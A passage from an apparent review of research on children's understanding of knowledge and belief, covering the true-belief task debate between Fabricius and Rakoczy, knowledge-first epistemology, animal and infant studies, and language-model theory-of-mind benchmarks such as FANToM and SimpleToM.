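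The 2017 curve seemed to support this explanation. Four- to six-year-olds failed even though the character saw the move and stayed in the room. Children following Fabricius's rules should have concluded that she knew where the object was and would look there.

Fabricius and colleagues replied that the German question had included the word *zuerst*, "first", which the published English wording left out. In their view, the word suggests that the first search will fail and so prompts children to apply the rules. In a 2004 study by Roshan Rai and Peter Mitchell, when the character stayed, 84% of five-year-olds answered correctly if the question did not contain "first", and 25% if it did. But the rival account could also explain these errors as the result of a misleading hint in the question.

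Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy then made the question less trivial by adding a second character. A horse and an ape watched someone put an object in a box. The ape left, the horse saw the object move to another box, and then the horse left too. When both returned, the experimenter asked where each thought the object was. The second character made the story longer, but asking about the horse now made sense because the ape was mistaken.

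Four-year-olds judged the horse correctly about 70% of the time and six-year-olds about 83%, compared with 21% and 15% for the single character. They usually got both animals right in the same story, and children who did well on one question now tended to do well on the other. False-belief scores hardly changed.

The researchers had also replaced "look first" with "think", so the second character may not fully explain the children's success. Even with the new wording, the result is a problem for Fabricius, because his rules predict failure when a character leaves and comes back without being able to see the object, as the horse did. He could still argue that the children were not applying the rules afresh, because the experimenter had asked them shortly before the test questions who was present for the move.

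Other experiments by Rakoczy's group support the idea that the question causes children's failures. Children had no difficulty with true-belief tasks when there was no spoken question or when the experimenter introduced the question as one for babies. An easy question should seem odder after a harder one, but Pesch and colleagues found no significant effect of whether children heard true-belief or false-belief stories first.

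### The 2025 experiment

In *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025) independently varied the features that each side considers important. They tested 165 children aged four to seven by video call. Each child heard a standard false-belief story, then two true-belief stories about a cat that sees a flower move from one box to another.

Each child heard one of four versions of the story. Two versions had the features that should prompt perceptual access reasoning. The cat left after the move and came back, nobody reminded the child of what the cat had seen, and the question asked where the cat would look first. In the other two, the cat returned before the move, saw it and stayed, the experimenter reminded the child of this, and the question did not contain "first". One version of each kind also had a cow that missed the move, to make the question about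 the cat less trivial.

| Version | Rules prompted? | Mistaken cow? | Result for the cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Yes | No | 20% correct, below chance |
| Access features changed | No | No | Above chance |
| Cow added | Yes | Yes | Above chance |
| Both changed | No | Yes | Above chance |

These results are for the 117 children who had passed the first false-belief story, since they should find true-belief tasks difficult. Changing either set of features improved success. Both accounts can explain the baseline failure, and each predicted one of the improvements.

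In the decisive version, the rules should apply but the cow is also present. Both animals leave, return and cannot see the flower. A child using perceptual access reasoning should conclude that neither animal knows where the flower is and send both to the empty box. A child who names the flower's real location should send both to the box with the flower. Neither method gives the correct answer for both animals, yet children answered correctly for both more often than expected by chance.

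Schidelko and Rakoczy conclude that children understand belief by age four at the latest. They do not see the improvement from changing the access features alone as a problem for their account, because they do not claim that trivial questions are the only source of difficulty.

The paper is less clear about how well children did. A table of combined answers is labelled as covering both versions with a cow, but its counts add up to only 41 children, about as many as heard one version. Of these, 34 judged both animals correctly in the first story and 28 in the second.

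### The 2026 exchange

Fabricius replied in 2026 that the average in the decisive version hid a difference between ages. The sample included seven-year-olds, who should understand belief according to his account too. In his reanalysis, the seven-and-a-half-year-olds averaged 90% and the four-and-a-half-year-olds 55%, no better than guessing, so only the older group performed as Rakoczy's account predicts.

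In their October 2026 reply, *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, Rakoczy and Schidelko objected that Fabricius had included children who failed the initial false-belief story. Such children are more common at four than at seven, and neither side expects them to judge both animals correctly. Among the children who passed, every age group got at least 75% right on true belief, with no effect of age.

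They are right about whom to include, because the puzzle concerns children who pass false-belief tasks, and by Fabricius's rules the younger ones should do *worse* than chance when the cat returns. But there were only about ten children of each age in each version, and fewer four-year-olds once those who failed the first story are removed. With so few children, a score of either 75% or 55% is weak evidence about four-year-olds in general. Rakoczy and Schidelko also acknowledge that their analysis of the decisive version was exploratory, because they had not set out its logic clearly enough when they registered the study.

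A larger problem is that children could solve the decisive version with a slightly different rule that requires no understanding of belief. A child could consider only who saw the last move, and predict that the cat, who saw it, will choose the right box and that the cow, who didn't, will choose the wrong one. There are only two boxes, so only one can be wrong. Fabricius's theory excludes this reasoning because it says that children ignore what someone saw before leaving, unless something draws attention to it. The experiment is therefore good evidence against his theory as he states it, but it does not show that the children were thinking about what the cow believed.

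Fabricius might also argue that the cow draws attention to what the cat saw, much as a reminder does. That would save the theory but weaken it, since almost any helpful change to a story could count as a reminder. Schidelko and Rakoczy already complain that the theory does not specify what interrupts a person's access, and ask whether a blink or a turn of the head would.

### What each side still has to explain

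Fabricius has to explain why children can keep track of two returning characters and give different answers about them. He also needs a way to predict which stories will prompt children to judge access again, because otherwise his theory is consistent with both success and failure.

Rakoczy's side has to explain why children do so well when the character stays and the question does not contain "first". The answer is at least as obvious in that case as when the character leaves and returns, so the question should seem just as odd. Reminders and the word "first" may affect how children interpret the question, but it is less clear why the character's return should affect it.

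The errors with three options are also a problem for Rakoczy's side. A question about someone with a false belief is not trivial, yet some children who avoid the real answer choose one that the person has no reason to believe. The word "first" may explain many of the errors about hiding places, but it cannot explain the errors about boxes, because the question about boxes did not contain that word. Rakoczy's side also has no direct evidence of why children recover at ages eight to ten, and Schidelko and Rakoczy say they do not know why.

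The two accounts may be closer than they seem. In their 2026 reply, Rakoczy and Schidelko allow that children could understand belief from age four and still sometimes fall back on perceptual access reasoning. Schidelko and Rakoczy had suggested in 2025 that a character who leaves and returns creates a conflict for children, who may think that the character has a true belief but hesitate to say that she *knows*.

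### A step towards understanding belief, or a substitute for it

According to Fabricius, children who do not yet understand belief rely instead on judging who has perceptual access. In this account, they also differ from adults in thinking that a person knows something only while perceiving it. This would explain why many children in Friedman and colleagues' experiments misjudged what the puppet knew when it returned.

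Fabricius and colleagues also call perceptual access reasoning the "developmental precursor" of understanding belief. They mean at least that it comes before children understand belief, but they accept that only long-term studies could show whether every child goes through it.

On Rakoczy's account, children judge access as a step in working out a belief. The child uses the fact that the cow missed the move to infer that it still thinks the flower is in the first box. By contrast, Beate Sodian, a developmental psychologist who commented on the monograph, holds that an implicit understanding of belief already guides children's early reasoning about access and knowledge, according to Fabricius's summary of her view on Monograph Matters (2022).

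The evidence favours the view that many children can use what someone saw earlier, even after that person has left and returned. Fabricius's rules don't allow for this, but it is still knowledge of who saw what. When there are only two places to choose from, that knowledge is enough to pass both the false-belief and true-belief tasks, as well as the two-container stories given to language models.

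A story with two returning characters and three hiding places would be a better test. One character would see every move. The second would see the object go into A and then B, but miss its move to C. A child who knows only that the second character missed something has no reason to prefer B to A. If the question does not contain "first" and the order of A and B varies, a child who chooses B for the second character and C for the other has used what each saw to work out where each thinks the object is.

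## Whether the concept of knowledge comes before the concept of belief

Many four-year-olds can keep track of who saw what. They might think of the person who looked as knowing something, as having a true belief about it, or simply as someone who will get it right. Philosophers have traditionally treated knowing as a more complicated idea than believing. On the classical view, to know something is to believe it correctly and with good reason. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people who meet these conditions and still lack knowledge. In an example from Nagel, a cage holds a hidden zebra and a donkey painted to look like one. A visitor who sees only the donkey reasonably and correctly believes that there is a zebra in the cage, but does not know it. Many philosophers responded to Gettier by adding or replacing conditions, but still assumed that knowledge was some kind of true belief.

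Phillips and colleagues argued in 2021 that the idea of knowledge comes before the idea of belief. On their reading of the evidence, the ability to attribute knowledge evolved earlier than the ability to attribute belief and appears earlier in childhood, and adults use it faster and more automatically. They add that it may survive in patients who have trouble attributing beliefs. If knowledge is belief with something added, by contrast, people should need the idea of belief first.

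### Four marks of knowledge attribution

Apes and infants cannot say "she knows", so researchers need another way to tell whether they attribute knowledge. Phillips and colleagues look for four signs. The table gives a test case for each.

| Mark | Test case | Response that fits attributing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| People can know only what is true | Sally is sure the chocolate is in the basket, but it is in the box | Not treating Sally as knowing where it is |
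| Knowledge can come through any sense, or by inference | One person sees food go into a tin, and another only hears it drop in | Expecting both to go to the tin |
| Knowledge is more than true belief | The visitor sees the painted donkey but not the zebra | Not treating the visitor as knowing, although the visitor is right |
| Others can know what one does not | Somebody has looked into a closed box, and the observer has not | Relying on that person to find out what is in it |

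Nagel objects that three of these marks do not separate knowledge from true belief, because true beliefs have them too. Nobody can have a true belief in a falsehood, true beliefs can come through any sense, and other people have true beliefs that one lacks. The remaining mark is only that knowledge is something more than true belief, which leaves the difference unspecified.

If Nagel is right, the informative cases are those in which someone has a true belief without knowledge, like the visitor at the cage. Very few experiments with children or animals include such a case.

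### Apes and monkeys

In experiments published in 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues had chimpanzees compete for food. A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee faced each other across a room with two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant. Subordinates got a slight head start, and they went more often for the piece that only they could see.

In 2001 the same group tested whether subordinates also consider what a dominant *has seen*. The food now lay on the subordinate's side of a barrier, so the dominant could not see it when the two animals entered. Subordinates tried for the food more often if the dominant had not watched the experimenters hide it. They also tried more often when the experimenters replaced a dominant that had watched with one that had not, which suggests that subordinates kept track of which individual had seen the food.

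A dominant that knows where the food is also believes that it is there, so these results do not show which state, if either, the subordinates attributed to it. Juliane Kaminski, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello (2008) used a game in which an animal could have a belief about where the food was without knowing where it was. Two chimpanzees watched an experimenter hide a good piece of food under one of several cups. The experimenter then lifted the food and either put it back or moved it to a different cup, sometimes while one animal, the competitor, could not see. The competitor chose a cup first, out of the other's sight. The other chimpanzee could then gamble on finding the good food or take a guaranteed but poorer piece.

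A competitor that doesn't see the good food put back under the same cup will still choose that cup, so gambling on the food is pointless. But if the food moves to a different cup unseen, the competitor will choose the old cup and leave the good food behind. Six-year-olds who played the game took account of this difference. The chimpanzees did not, although in a simpler version they had taken account of which hiding places a competitor had seen.

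Daniel Horschler, Laurie Santos and Evan MacLean (2019) found something similar in rhesus monkeys. A person watched a piece of fruit go into one of two boxes. While the person could not see, the fruit came out and went back into the same box. When someone has seen where the fruit is but reaches into the wrong box, monkeys usually look longer, as if they had expected the person to choose correctly. After the unseen movement, they showed no sign of this expectation.

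These are the results that best fit a concept of knowledge without a concept of belief. The monkeys treated a person who was right about the fruit as if that person were ignorant. But they could have been following a simpler rule that involves no mental state, such as "expect nothing of someone who missed the object's last movement". The story is also a weak example of being right without knowing. If someone picks up a man's keys from the kitchen table while he isn't looking and puts them straight back, most people would probably still say he knows where his keys are.

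The contrast with belief holds better for monkeys than for apes. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye and colleagues reported that apes watching films looked towards the place where a person mistakenly expected to find something. Cognition and Culture's *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?* cites this as some evidence that great apes can track false beliefs, and notes no such evidence for monkeys. In 2025 Luke Townrow and Krupenye added to the evidence on knowledge and ignorance, reporting that three bonobos pointed to a hidden treat sooner and more often when their human partner had not seen where it was.

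### How quickly adults judge knowledge and belief

If adults work out what a person knows by first working out what that person believes, they should be slower to judge knowledge than belief. Phillips, Knobe and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence for evaluations of knowledge prior to belief*, tested this with short stories. In one, Mira looks through a telescope at a bright dot, which is Neptune. In the true-belief version, she has followed her astronomy book correctly. In the ignorance version, she has not opened the book and points the telescope at some dots that catch her eye. In the false-belief version, she has misread the book and thinks the dot is Mercury.

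After each story, people decided as fast as they could whether a sentence such as "Mira knows she is looking at Neptune" or "Mira thinks she is looking at Neptune" was true. The table gives average times for correct answers.

| Experiment | People recruited | "Knows" | "Thinks" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 200 | 2,814 ms | 2,991 ms | 177 ms |
| English, repeated | 501 | 2,486 ms | 2,546 ms | 60 ms |
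| French (*savoir* and *penser*) | 150 | 2,565 ms | 2,730 ms | 164 ms |
| Other English verbs | 250 | 2,363 ms | 2,433 ms | 70 ms |

The French experiment helps to rule out word frequency as the explanation. In English, "know that" is about one and a half times as common as "think that", but in French, *penser que* is more common than *savoir que* by about the same margin. The last experiment compared factive verbs such as "realize" and "recognize" with verbs such as "believe" and "guess". People were faster with the factive verbs, even though these were longer and rarer.

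The difference depended on the story, however. In the English experiments, it was about 180 milliseconds for the ignorance stories and about 15 milliseconds, too small to be reliable, for the stories in which the person believed something else. It was also small for the true-belief stories, where it may come from how the sentences sound, since it is odd to say that Mira "thinks" she is looking at Neptune when she plainly knows it. Phillips and colleagues had 537 other people rate how odd each sentence sounded. When they controlled for these ratings, the difference in the true-belief stories disappeared, but the ratings did not explain the difference in the other stories.

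This pattern is less of a problem for the traditional view than the averages suggest. On that view, knowing is believing plus some further conditions, so a reader has to check every condition, including belief, to accept "Mira knows", but needs to find only one that fails to reject it. Mira did not open her book, so the reader can immediately reject "knows". Rejecting "thinks" takes longer, because she might have taken the dot for Neptune anyway. The traditional view therefore allows for quick answers about "knows" in the ignorance stories, where the difference was largest. It has more trouble with quick answers in the true-belief stories, but the oddness of "thinks" may explain those.

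The results are evidence against the idea that people always work out what someone believes before they consider what that person knows. They don't show whether belief is part of what people mean by knowledge.

### The argument from development

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that knowledge cannot be broken down into belief plus other conditions. In a footnote to *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000), he observed that the traditional view implies something about the order in which children acquire the two concepts. Antilici, in *Knowledge First* (2024), sets out the resulting argument:

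1. If the concept of belief is part of the concept of knowledge, children acquire the concept of belief before the concept of knowledge.
2. Children do not acquire the concept of belief before the concept of knowledge.
3. Therefore the concept of belief is not part of the concept of knowledge.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but either premise could be false. If both concepts are innate, they could appear at the same time even though one is part of the other. Antilici sets this possibility aside and argues against the second premise.

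Defenders support that premise by arguing that children acquire the concept of knowledge first. They point out that children generally pass the drawer task before the false-belief task and start using "know" before "think". They also say that young children treat "think" as factive, accepting "Sally thinks the marble is in the box" only if the marble is there. Antilici raises three challenges to this case, which are meant to show only that the evidence is compatible with belief coming first.

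### Understanding belief without showing it

Antilici's first challenge is that three-year-olds may have the concept of belief but fail false-belief tasks for other reasons, as Bloom and German also warned. Some simplified tasks support this. Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016) removed the object from the scene, so children did not have to ignore its real location, and gave them practice answering "where" questions. Children of two and a half then succeeded, and later studies have replicated the result. But a child could also pass such a task by pointing to the last place the object had been.

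Siegal and Beattie (1991) made a smaller change by asking where Sally would look *first*. They thought children might otherwise take "Where will Sally look?" to mean "Where will Sally have to look to find it?" Most three-year-olds now answered correctly. Fabricius would attribute this to the word "first", which he thinks pushes children towards an empty box. If that were the whole explanation, these children should also have started failing the true-belief version, but they did not. Five-year-olds in later experiments did fail true-belief questions that contained "first", so the word may affect older children differently.

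The evidence from word learning has a similar weakness. "I think it's in the box" is often a cautious way of saying that it is in the box, so children may take a sentence about what someone thinks as a claim about the world. Lewis, Hacquard and Lidz (2017) added a second character with a different belief to make clear that the sentence was about what someone thought. This raised three-year-olds' performance from below chance to chance. Wording evidently matters, but children who perform at chance have not shown that they understand belief.

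Given this challenge, we cannot simply equate failing a false-belief task with lacking the concept of belief. But the challenge does not explain why children need more help to show that they understand belief than to show that they understand knowledge. Defenders of the view that knowledge comes first could take that difference as a sign that knowledge is the simpler concept.

### One standard for knowledge and another for belief

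Antilici's second challenge is that defenders apply a stricter test to belief than to knowledge. Psychologists who think children acquire the concept of belief at about four usually reason that understanding belief means understanding that a mind can represent the world wrongly. They conclude that three-year-olds, who fail false-belief tasks, do not yet think of minds as representing the world. But knowledge is also a way of representing the world, so by the same reasoning three-year-olds lack the adult concept of knowledge too, whatever they say about Polly. Fabricius and colleagues likewise do not credit children who use perceptual access reasoning with the adult concept, even though the rules these children use contain the word "know".

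Antilici discusses two ways of lowering the standard. Nagel (2017) suggests that someone has the concept of knowledge if they see that people can represent the world differently. A child who realises that Polly's picture of the drawer is incomplete meets this condition, even if they don't understand that the picture could be inaccurate. Jonathan Phillips and Aaron Norby (2021) set a lower standard still, on which a child represents knowledge if, in many situations, they respond differently depending on whether someone has it.

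Antilici replies that three-year-olds may then have the concept of belief too. Many of them pass the diverse-beliefs task, in which Linda thinks her cat is somewhere other than where the child guessed. They seem to see that Linda represents the world differently, and their predictions follow her belief. Three-year-olds understand both knowledge and belief on the lenient standard, and neither on the strict one.

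One could resist this conclusion by questioning whether the diverse-beliefs task tests children's understanding of belief. Westra and Carruthers (2017) suggest that young children may hear "Linda thinks the cat is in the garden" as information about where the cat is. A child who hears it this way doesn't need to consider Linda's belief to predict correctly that she will look in the garden.

Antilici's reply also works better for some countries than for others. In Australia and the United States, children usually pass the diverse-beliefs task before the drawer task, but in China, Iran and Turkey the order is reversed. If passing each task shows that a child has the corresponding concept, many children in those three countries acquire the concept of knowledge first, which would support the argument from development. To avoid this result, Antilici would have to deny that the drawer task tests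 for the concept of knowledge.

It is also unclear what children understand when they answer "she doesn't know". Cognition and Culture points out that a false belief is a genuine mental state, but that it is far from obvious that failing to know a fact is one. A child might say that Polly doesn't know what is in the drawer because Polly has no connection with its contents, without thinking about Polly's mind.

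### What children mean when they say that Polly does not know

Antilici's third challenge is that most tasks cannot show which of the two concepts a child is using. For example, Polly has never looked in the drawer, so she neither knows nor believes that it contains a toy dog. The experimenter asks whether she "knows", but a three-year-old might take the word to mean "believes", or "believes correctly". The right answer is "no" on every reading, so a child who has only the concept of belief can still pass.

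Asking children what other people know would help separate the readings. The table shows how a child should answer "Does this person know what is there?" or "Does this person know where it is?", depending on what the child means by "know".

| Person | "Know" means know | "Know" means believe correctly | "Know" means have a belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polly, who never looked in the drawer | No | No | No |
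| Someone who did look in the drawer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sally, who missed the chocolate being moved | No | No | Yes |
| The visitor who saw the painted donkey | No | Yes | Yes |

Children who say that Sally does not know where her chocolate is cannot take "know" to mean merely "have a belief". To rule out that they take it to mean "believe correctly", we would need a case like the visitor's. The closest case in the experiments on looking and knowing is Gonzales's doll, which only guessed where the pencil was and got it right. Most children said the doll had known. Their answer fits "believe correctly" better than it fits the adult meaning of "know". It fits "get it right" even better, and a child can use "know" in that sense without a concept of either knowledge or belief.

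Defenders also cite evidence from older children. In the story by Fabricius and colleagues, someone takes Maxi's chocolate out of the cupboard and puts it back, so Maxi's belief that it is there is true partly by luck. Children of about four and a half did poorly on this task, which Phillips and colleagues took as a sign that children this age can attribute knowledge but not mere true belief.

Antilici points out that five-year-olds did no better in another story from the same research, in which the character watched the object move, left and came back. Nothing happened while the character was away, so the character knew where the object was. The children's difficulty was therefore not limited to lucky true beliefs. The other papers that Phillips and colleagues cite for the claim did not use stories of this kind.

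A good test would need someone with knowledge to behave differently from someone with a true belief. Antilici suggests adapting Williamson's example of a burglar searching a house for a diamond. A burglar who knows that the diamond is there should keep searching. A burglar with only a true belief is more likely to come across misleading evidence and give up. Philosophers disagree about whether knowledge makes this difference, but the test depends on whether people expect it to. Turri's *Knowledge Attributions and Behavioral Predictions* provides some evidence that they do. In two experiments, saying that someone knew something had a stronger effect on people's predictions of behaviour, and led to faster predictions, than saying that the person believed it.

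### Infants

The earliest evidence for knowledge attribution comes from six-month-olds. When a person repeatedly reaches for one of two objects and later reaches for the other, infants look longer, which suggests that they had concluded the person preferred the first. Luo and Johnson (2009) found that six-month-olds drew this conclusion only if the person could see both objects, and not if the second object was behind a screen or behind the person's back.

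The infants evidently took account of what the person could see. But a person who sees both objects knows and believes that there are two, while a person who sees only one does neither. As with Polly, the experiment cannot show whether the infants attributed knowledge, belief or only seeing to the person.

Defenders of the view that knowledge comes first need evidence that infants can recognize what others know but not what others falsely believe. The best-known experiment on false belief in infancy suggests that infants can recognize false beliefs too. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) showed 15-month-olds a toy that moved from one box to another while a person was absent. The infants looked longer when the person later reached into the box that now contained the toy, as if they had expected the person to search the original box.

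Phillips and colleagues give little weight to such findings, partly because other researchers have had trouble repeating them. Powell and colleagues (2018) failed twice to reproduce this one. They did reproduce an experiment in which an adult struggles to open the box where she left a toy, and infants help by getting the toy from its new place. But infants would help in the same way if they thought only that the adult did not know where her toy was. Priewasser and colleagues (2018) found support for this simpler explanation by having the adult try to open a third, unrelated box. Most infants still fetched the toy. If they had thought she believed it was in the first box, they should have realised that she wanted the third box open for some other reason.

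Antilici replies that failed replications affect both sides. Two other attempts to reproduce the helping experiment failed, although infants could have succeeded in it just by recognising ignorance. A 2019 meta-analysis by Barone and colleagues found that infants were more likely to pass than fail false-belief tasks based on looking time, although unpublished failures may have inflated that result. A 2020 meta-analysis by Holland and Phillips found that tests of knowledge replicate better than tests of false belief, but two-thirds of its knowledge tests came from a single study of adults, and its other two studies showed no such difference.

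Experiments that compare ignorance with false belief directly are more useful. Knudsen and Liszkowski (2012) had 18-month-olds watch an adult look for a toy when the containers held something unpleasant. If the adult wrongly believed that the toy was in a particular container, infants mostly pointed to that one, as if to warn her. If she did not know where the toy was, they pointed to both. Infants who could recognise only ignorance should have responded the same way in both cases.

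It would be premature to conclude from this that infants understand belief, but the infant research does not show an age at which they can attribute knowledge and not belief. Southgate and Vernetti (2014) reported that six-month-olds, who were the same age as Luo and Johnson's infants, expected a person to reach for a box when she wrongly thought it contained a ball, but not when she wrongly thought it didn't.

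### Why knowledge might be easier to attribute

Even if these disputes leave open which concept develops first, the idea that knowledge is easier to attribute than belief needs an explanation. Westra accepts the idea in *Why is knowledge faster than (true) belief?* and looks for one. To attribute a false belief to Sally, a person has to hold two incompatible pictures of the room in mind, one with the chocolate in the box and one with it in the basket. This burdens memory and self-control. Attributing knowledge to Anne requires no second, conflicting picture, because what she knows matches what the observer takes to be true.

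Matching reality cannot be the whole answer, because a true belief does that too. Westra adds that an observer who attributes knowledge to someone can update their picture of that person's view of the world along with their own view. If two people watch the same event, each can update both views at once. But someone who is right by luck could easily have been wrong, or could soon go wrong, so the observer must keep that person's view separate and watch for mismatches, much as with a false belief.

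Westra predicts from this that attributing knowledge should be about as slow as attributing belief in cases like that of Lois Lane, who knows that Superman can fly but does not know that Clark Kent can. The observer knows that Superman and Clark Kent are the same man and Lois does not, so the observer cannot simply assume that she sees the world the same way.

The account fits shared knowledge well but has gaps. If Suzy knows where to buy an Italian newspaper and the observer does not, the observer has no picture of the shop's location to share with her. The account also does not explain why adults were so quick to deny that Mira knew what she was looking at, since a denial does not involve sharing a picture of the world.

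Cases like Lois Lane's may also help explain why researchers disagree about which concept comes first. Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, answer "yes and no", depending on the type of knowledge. A child could recognise that someone is aware of a fact without realising that a person can know something about a man under one name and not under another. Rakoczy and colleagues reported in 2015 that children come to understand this second point at about the same time as belief. If so, a simple form of knowledge attribution might develop before the concept of belief, but the full adult concept of knowledge would not.

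Nagel offers a different explanation of why knowledge is easier to recognise than belief. On this view, knowing is a single kind of mental state that necessarily connects people to the truth, while believing is a looser version that may not. Many more circumstances can lead to a belief than to knowledge, so the signs of belief are harder to learn. People often recognise someone's false belief from what that person knew earlier. For example, Sally thinks the chocolate is in the basket because that is where she last knew it to be.

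This would explain why some animals and children seem to attribute knowledge but not belief, while researchers have found none that do the reverse. It is also a stronger claim than Phillips and colleagues make, since they allow that the two abilities may be independent.

In *Knowing, Believing, and Acting as if You Know*, Ninan suggests how belief attribution could depend on knowledge attribution. When Maxi wrongly believes that his chocolate is in the drawer, he acts just as he would if he knew it was there. Attributing the belief to him may just be expecting him to act as if he knew. If so, nobody could attribute beliefs without having the concept of knowledge. This would also explain why some people say that a nervous student knows an answer but does not believe it. The student has the knowledge but does not act like someone who has it.

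Turri's results are a problem for this proposal. If people expected believers to act like knowers, their predictions should be about the same whether they heard that someone knew a thing or believed it. Ninan might reply that acting *normally* as if one knew leaves room for differences, such as the burglar giving up sooner. But then something in the concept of belief would have to explain the burglar's behaviour, and Ninan's proposal does not yet describe it.

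### Learning from people who know

Phillips and colleagues think that people attribute knowledge mainly in order to learn from others about the world. For example, someone can find food by following a person who knows where it is. Nagel adds that recognising that someone knows something gives the observer a direct reason to accept it, whereas recognising a belief does not, because the observer must also work out whether the belief is true. The visitor who reports a zebra happens to be right, but the visitor's state of mind does not guarantee that the report is true.

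One published commentary on their article argues that human social learning requires attributing beliefs to others, as well as knowledge. There is a good case for this, because people learn from parents and teachers who are sometimes wrong, and they argue with one another about what is true. Someone who could see others only as knowing or not knowing something would have to either accept or ignore what they said. To correct a mistake, or to consider a claim before accepting it, a person has to treat it as something that someone believes. But this shows only that mature human learning needs both abilities. Young children could start by learning from people who know things, and learn to deal with mistaken people later.

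If that is how they start, young children should be good at recognising that others know things they themselves do not. The three-year-olds in Schmidt and Pyers's study did not know which animal was in the box, so they had good reason to rely on the adult who had looked, but they did about as well as if they had guessed.

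## Asking language models who knows what

Many tests of theory of mind in language models copy the Sally-Anne story, so a wrong answer does not show which step of the reasoning failed. Some researchers therefore ask models directly who knows a piece of information. Their first results, from 2023 and 2024, are for models that are now well out of date, but such answers are still hard to interpret.

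### Conversations that people leave and rejoin

For *FANToM*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write 256 small-group conversations, and human annotators checked them. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away, Linda tells David and Sally that her new dog is a golden retriever. Nobody mentions the breed again after Kailey comes back.

An access question states the information and asks who knows it. An answerability question leaves the information out and asks who could correctly answer a question such as "What breed is Linda's dog?" For an answerability question, the model has to find the breed in the conversation before working out who heard it. In some versions the model lists everyone who knows, and in others it answers yes or no about one person at a time.

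In another conversation, Hazel describes her retirement investments and leaves before Alec returns. Hazel still knows what she invested in and Alec does not, so a model would be wrong to assume that whoever is present at the end knows. Fabricius thinks young children judge knowledge only by what people can perceive now. Someone who did this could wrongly conclude that Hazel no longer knows.

Kim and colleagues also asked what the person who had been away believed, but even this question was about ignorance rather than false belief. The options for Kailey were that she believes the dog is a golden retriever and that she does not know the breed.

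The table gives scores for GPT-4 in June 2023 and for 11 computer science students, who together answered 32 sets of questions. A list counts as correct only if it names everyone who knows and nobody else. The yes-or-no rows show F1 scores, which can be read roughly as percentages correct.

| Question | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to think step by step | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access, list | 36.4 | 63.6 | 90.6 |
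| Answerability, list | 37.8 | 51.1 | 90.6 |
| Access, yes or no | 90.3 | 92.1 | – |
| Answerability, yes or no | 85.9 | 88.5 | – |
| Belief, two options | 73.3 | 80.6 | 93.8 |

Kim and colleagues argue that a model has only an "illusory" theory of mind if it picks the right belief but cannot list who knows the underlying fact. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because lists are much harder to get right by luck. Guessing yes or no for each of four people in a conversation would produce the correct list one time in 16, while guessing between two beliefs works half the time. But luck does not explain the whole difference. If GPT-4 had been right about each person 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would have got about two-thirds of four-person lists right.

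The form of the question also affected which mistakes models made. When listing who knew something, they more often included people who did not know than left out people who did. With yes-or-no questions, they were more likely to answer that people did not know things they had heard. Thinking step by step made models less likely to say that people knew things they did not, but most models then left out more people who did know. For those models, some of the apparent improvement may just come from answering "doesn't know" more often.

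*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, October 2026) tested twelve newer and older models on two-option FANToM questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got 72.2% right, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, got 77.6%. Having to reply with only an option's label may have lowered Luna's score. The scores cover all the FANToM questions, so they do not show how well either model did on access alone. The study did not include the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4.

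### Mary and the mouldy crisps

If a model can tell that someone is unaware of a fact, it should be able to use this to predict what that person will do. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary carries the can to the supermarket checkout. The model answers three questions:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
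2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
3. Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

The stories cover ten kinds of situation, including second-hand goods with hidden flaws and locked phones. They avoid words such as "see" and "notice", so the model has to infer that nobody can see into a sealed can. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those in which three annotators approved every part. They later added results for newer models, including GPT-5. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

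| Model | Aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o almost always recognised that the character was unaware, but usually called it unreasonable for the character to act as an unaware person would. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o but worse than o1-preview, which came out about a year before GPT-5.

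The wording may account for some of these errors. A model could take "Was that reasonable?" to mean "Was that a good idea, given the mould?" And when one of a story's two sentences is about mould, a reader may expect somebody to find the mould. However, Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently than the models do, so the wording probably doesn't explain all of the errors.

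Models did much better when reminded of their own answers about awareness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgment. GPT-4o improved as much on behaviour but reached only 42% on judgment. Asking the models to think step by step helped less. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep away because of the snake, without considering whether the neighbour knew about it.

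Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found a wider gap than Gu and colleagues did in the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. It scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour, compared with 88.1% and 38.5% in Gu and colleagues' test. The size of the gap evidently depends on how researchers run the test. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%. Showing the model an answered question from a related story raised the behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered the judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%. Both scores should have risen if the example had taught the model to take account of what characters know.

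### The transparent bag

The characters in SimpleToM are always unaware of the hidden fact. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, examined the opposite case by slightly changing familiar stories so that a character can see the truth. Ullman was responding to Michal Kosinski's report that GPT-3.5 did about as well as a nine-year-old on false-belief stories.

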